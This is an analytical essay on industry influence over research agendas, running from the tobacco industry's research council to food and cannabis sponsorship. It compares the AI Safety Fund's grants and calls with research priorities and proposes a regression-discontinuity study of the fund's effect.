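For *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) searched three databases for research on corporate influence over research agendas in any field, up to September 2017, and found 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics by source of funding. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where the team worked, these 19 showed that industry tends to favor questions about products, processes or activities that companies can sell. Seven other articles analyzed internal company documents, and ten used surveys or interviews.

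Canada, for example, legalized cannabis in October 2018, and the following month two universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists research topics that include the medical potential of the plant's compounds, how to grow it in a cold climate, and its possible role in dealing with the opioid crisis. These are all reasonable topics, and favorable results on any of them would help the companies sell more cannabis.

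The food industry has a different reason to choose topics carefully, since some of its products contribute to obesity and diabetes. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by food companies, in which about 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. These figures would be more convincing alongside the same figures for publicly funded research, because exercise may be popular with every funder.

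Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish whether a company persuaded researchers to change topics or found researchers who were already interested. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found university research shifted toward companies' needs and others that found no significant shift. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' views, quotes one who complains that industry "only provides funding for certain kinds of issue", but cautions that such comments are opinions rather than measurements.

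### The tobacco industry's research council

The clearest historical case is American tobacco. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the major cigarette companies announced a joint research committee. They renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. By the time it closed in the late 1990s as part of the industry's legal settlements, it had spent roughly $300 million on research.

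A board of outside scientists reviewed applications to the council, and the grantees worked at respected universities and published in ordinary journals. But much of the money went to basic research on cancer and other diseases, including the role of heredity, rather than to research on the harm that cigarettes do. The companies could then tell the public that they were paying for research and that scientists still had much to learn. Company lawyers also picked a separate group of "special projects" that could help the industry in court or in politics.

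In 1991 Michael Cummings and colleagues published a survey of scientists with grants from the council. The great majority believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. The council benefited from good scientists who answered other questions, so it did not need to recruit people who denied the dangers of smoking.

Historians know how this worked because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their files. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which examines an industry-funded study of secondhand smoke, says the release of millions of pages made such an analysis possible. Nobody has a comparable archive for the AI Safety Fund.

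The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because the council mostly avoided research on the main danger of its sponsors' product, while the AI Safety Fund pays people to look for dangers in its contributors' products. If the fund has changed what researchers study, it has done so by favoring some dangers over others.

### Research on AI funding

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies to tobacco companies. They looked up the funding of AI professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could find had received money from large technology companies. They argued that such money can influence the questions scientists ask and help companies find sympathetic academics.

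Their count measured how common industry money was several years ago, but not whether it changed what researchers studied. A professor who took a Google grant might have studied the same subject with a government grant.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covered a much larger set of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identified funders mainly from the acknowledgments. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are probably underestimates, since some researchers forget to name a funder.

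The team compared the academic fields that papers cited to see whether industry-funded papers were narrower. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, 75% in papers with public or charitable funding, and 72% in papers with no funding. Industry-funded papers were therefore slightly narrower, but the gap between them and papers with other funding was only two percentage points.

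The paper's full title also attributes "greater insularity" to industry-funded research, because these papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average. But papers with other funding, and papers with none, showed an even stronger tendency to cite papers in their own group, so this is poor evidence that industry money makes research unusually insular.

Perhaps more importantly, other researchers pay attention to industry-funded work. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. If people build on the papers they cite, a company's choice of topic could influence researchers who never take its money. Gnewuch and Ruas can't establish this influence, because companies may prefer to fund scientists who are already famous. Their data also end a year before the AI Safety Fund began.

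Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Their paper, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

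The team also searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with risks in actual use, such as medical and financial settings, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers covered these areas, compared with 6% of the universities'. Academics evidently neglect most of the same subjects, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. A keyword search will also miss relevant papers that use different words.

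Like the citation study, this one shows only a correlation. It is also less direct evidence about grants, because Strauss and colleagues compared authors by employer. A Stanford paper funded by Google would count as academic. If company grants were pulling university researchers toward the companies' interests, the two groups would look more alike, and this method would hide the effect.

### The fund's grants compared with its calls

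The AI Safety Fund's three open calls listed 15 research priorities between them. The table compares these with the 11 second-round grants, which the Frontier Model Forum announced by title only. Some projects could fit more than one row.

| Subject | Priorities in the calls | Second-round grants |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring biological danger | 4 | 3 (Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio) |
| Protection against biological misuse | 2 | 1 (California Institute of Technology) |
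| Measuring or predicting cyber danger | 4 | 3 (Illinois, Morgan State, Nemesys Insights) |
| Testing AI agents for unexpected behavior | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying, supervising and controlling agents | 3 | 3 (Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, Toronto) |
| Authenticating images, audio, video and text | 1 | 0 |
| Measuring how safely models behave under attack | 0 | 1 (FAR.AI) |

Nine of the 15 priorities (60%) and seven of the 11 grants (64%) were about measuring or predicting danger. The rest were about protection. The two shares are close, although reclassifying one grant would change the grants' share by nine points. The two known first-round projects, both biology benchmarks, also measured danger.

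The funded projects matched the fund's calls less closely on individual topics. No project title mentions removing dangerous knowledge from a model or making open models harder to tamper with, the only two protective measures in the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call. The fund also had not listed detecting dangerous proteins, the subject of the California project, or Toronto's idea of having agents punish one another, though that idea fits the general subject of the agent call. Applicants therefore had some influence over what the fund paid for.

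A match between grants and calls isn't evidence that the fund changed anyone's plans. A call for research on biology will produce grants for biology even if every winner had already intended to do the work. Several winners already specialized in the subject of their call. SecureBio was studying biological risks before the open calls, and Apollo Research had already published the work on deceptive models that the fund recommended to applicants.

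### What the calls left out

The fund's calls for proposals focused on deployed models, which mostly left research on the period before release to the companies. During that period, a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and its staff may already be using it.

None of the calls covered research on the companies' conduct, such as how long they take to fix a flaw after an outsider reports it. Such research can be cheap, because much of it needs documents and interviews rather than computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study that rated companies' safety policies, would not have fitted any of the calls.

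Limiting the grants to technical research also ruled out most work on laws, liability and government oversight, and on AI's effects on jobs and wages. The calls also did not cover ordinary customers who become dependent on a chatbot or follow its bad medical advice. Strauss and colleagues found only 22 papers on behavioral problems such as persuasion and flattery across all 11 institutions, after adjusting for shared authorship, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

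The fund requires projects to study deployed models, but this does little to fill this gap, because most of the funded projects test models on tasks the researchers set. To learn how a chatbot affects its users, researchers need to observe people using it or get records of their conversations from the company.

Most of these omissions are easy to defend, because a $10 million fund has to specialize and labor economists can apply elsewhere. Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for research on AI governance, which included security standards for AI developers. The omission of company conduct is harder to excuse, because the companies presented the fund as a way to support outside scrutiny.

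The calls also favored dangers for which someone other than the company is mainly to blame. Seven of the 11 second-round projects, or eight if the Illinois project is about attackers, appear to focus on people with bad intentions. The other three concern the behavior of AI agents. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 concerns harm from a product that works as the company intended. Strauss and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI companies' own risk reports, which they say focus on malicious use and ignore profit-driven uses that may do as much harm.

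One would expect this pattern if the companies had steered the fund toward comfortable subjects, but also if the fund's staff sincerely believed that engineered viruses and cyberattacks were the worst dangers, as many people with no connection to the companies do. The list of grants is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Whose work the fund recommended

The reading lists in the calls are another small test. The biosecurity call recommended nine works, including one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. The agent call recommended seven. Three of these came mainly from contributors, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and a fourth, a survey of watermarking, had co-authors at Google DeepMind. The cybersecurity call had no reading list.

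One Anthropic paper appears on both lists, so the fund recommended 15 different works. Four (27%) came mainly from its corporate contributors, and five (33%) had at least one author at a contributing company.

That is a large share for four companies, but they also publish a lot of the research in this field. In the sample Strauss and colleagues collected, 383 of the 1,178 safety papers, about a third, were from companies. The sample covers only 11 institutions, so it isn't a proper baseline, but it suggests that a knowledgeable, unbiased person could have drawn up similar lists.

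One recommendation in the biosecurity call looks more like habit than careful selection. The call recommends the Anthropic paper to people studying how a model could help hide the production of a biological weapon, but the paper is about how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and it has no experiments on biological weapons.

### Why the fund may have changed little

One defense of the fund's choices is that the companies' safety teams know which tests are missing. This could explain why the fund supported the virology benchmark, which companies have used, but not why it left out topics the companies would rather avoid.

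Funders outside the industry also favored research on misuse. The British government set up what is now UK AISI in November 2023, weeks after the fund's launch. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* describes the institute's job as examining, evaluating and testing new types of AI. Open Philanthropy's governance call also included model evaluations. If governments and philanthropists would have paid for the same work, the fund can't have changed the research agenda much.

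This reply is weaker if the companies helped to shape everyone else's priorities. The White House commitments of July 2023, which the companies made after talks with the government, already mentioned testing for biological and cyber risks. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* warns that corporate interests can influence institutions that have no direct link to a company. Nearly every AI safety funder has probably taken advice from someone at a leading AI company.

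The fund is also a minor donor. Jaan Tallinn, one of its contributors, expected to give $19.86 million in a single 2024 grant round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). That is well above the AI Safety Fund's entire pool. Twelve people made the recommendations for that round, and they did not need to follow the AI Safety Fund's calls. Another contributor, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, which criticizes several of the fund's corporate contributors by name. Some of the fund's philanthropists therefore support research on more critical questions elsewhere.

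However, a small fund can strongly affect research in a small specialty. Few teams can build a benchmark for bacterial weapons, and two or three grants could occupy most of them for a year. A benchmark can also influence research long after the grant ends, because developers try to measure and improve whatever has a convenient test.

### What would have happened without the money

The fund's effect on the research agenda is the difference between what researchers studied and what they would have studied without it. Only the first can be observed, so even complete information about the 11 grants cannot establish the effect.

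Without the fund, SecureBio might have built the same virology test with another donor's money, in which case the fund did not change the test itself. SecureBio might also have built the test a year later or worked on a different biological danger, or its staff might have taken jobs at an AI company.

Other donors make the effect still harder to trace. Suppose a research group has $1 million from a philanthropist and plans to spend half of it on a biology benchmark. It then wins $500,000 from the AI Safety Fund for that benchmark, and spends the $500,000 this frees up on a study of company conduct. The industry's money formally pays for the benchmark, but its effect is to fund the study, which would not otherwise have happened. The reverse can also happen, when a group uses unrestricted money to cover a budget overrun on a company-backed project.

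### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could get a much better answer by comparing the fund's winners with the applicants who narrowly lost. Teams just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, whereas the best and worst proposals probably came from very different teams. If the fund ranked its proposals, the 11th won a grant and the 12th did not, perhaps because one reviewer was slightly more generous. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

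The researchers would collect everything both groups published in the three years before and the three years after the decision. People who didn't know who had won would classify each paper by subject. Suppose the winners' share of papers on misuse rose from 40% to 70%, while the near-winners' share rose from 40% to 50%. The ten-point rise among the near-winners would reflect what was happening in the field anyway. The remaining 20 points of the winners' rise would be the estimated effect of the grant.

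Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this kind of comparison in 2011 to study research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They found that winning a grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Many losing applicants probably found money elsewhere. The study measured how much scientists published rather than which subjects they chose, but the small effect is a reason not to assume that a grantee would have done nothing without the grant.

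The AI Safety Fund is too small to support such a study by itself. For example, eight of the 11 winners and four of 11 near-winners might go on to publish mainly about misuse. Even if the grants had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

A larger study could include other programs. UK AISI funded 60 of the 101 teams shortlisted for its Alignment Project, leaving 41 unfunded teams for comparison. Including a purely philanthropic program would be even more useful. Any grant may move researchers toward its funder's interests, so comparing winners and losers within the AI Safety Fund could not show that industry money has a different effect from other funding. If Open Philanthropy's grants moved researchers just as far toward its own topics, the problem would be which topics each funder prefers, rather than an unusual power that companies have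 over scientists.

Comparing winners with losers would still miss some of the effect. Applicants had already read the fund's call, and many probably adapted their proposals to it. If both groups had moved toward the fund's topics before the decision, the comparison would not show that shift. The researchers would also need a group of similar scientists who never applied, and even they may have avoided certain subjects to stay employable at an AI company.

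The fund also offered to show strong proposals to other philanthropists. Some applicants who narrowly missed a grant may have carried out their projects with money from those philanthropists, which would make the fund's grants seem less important than they were. The researchers would have to ask each losing team what happened to its proposal.

The main obstacle is the lack of access to the applications. The Frontier Model Forum has published neither the names of the roughly 90 rejected applicants nor their scores. It could give these to a university team under a confidentiality agreement, with the applicants' consent. In the next round, it could also ask applicants, before they know the outcome, what they will work on if they don't get the grant.
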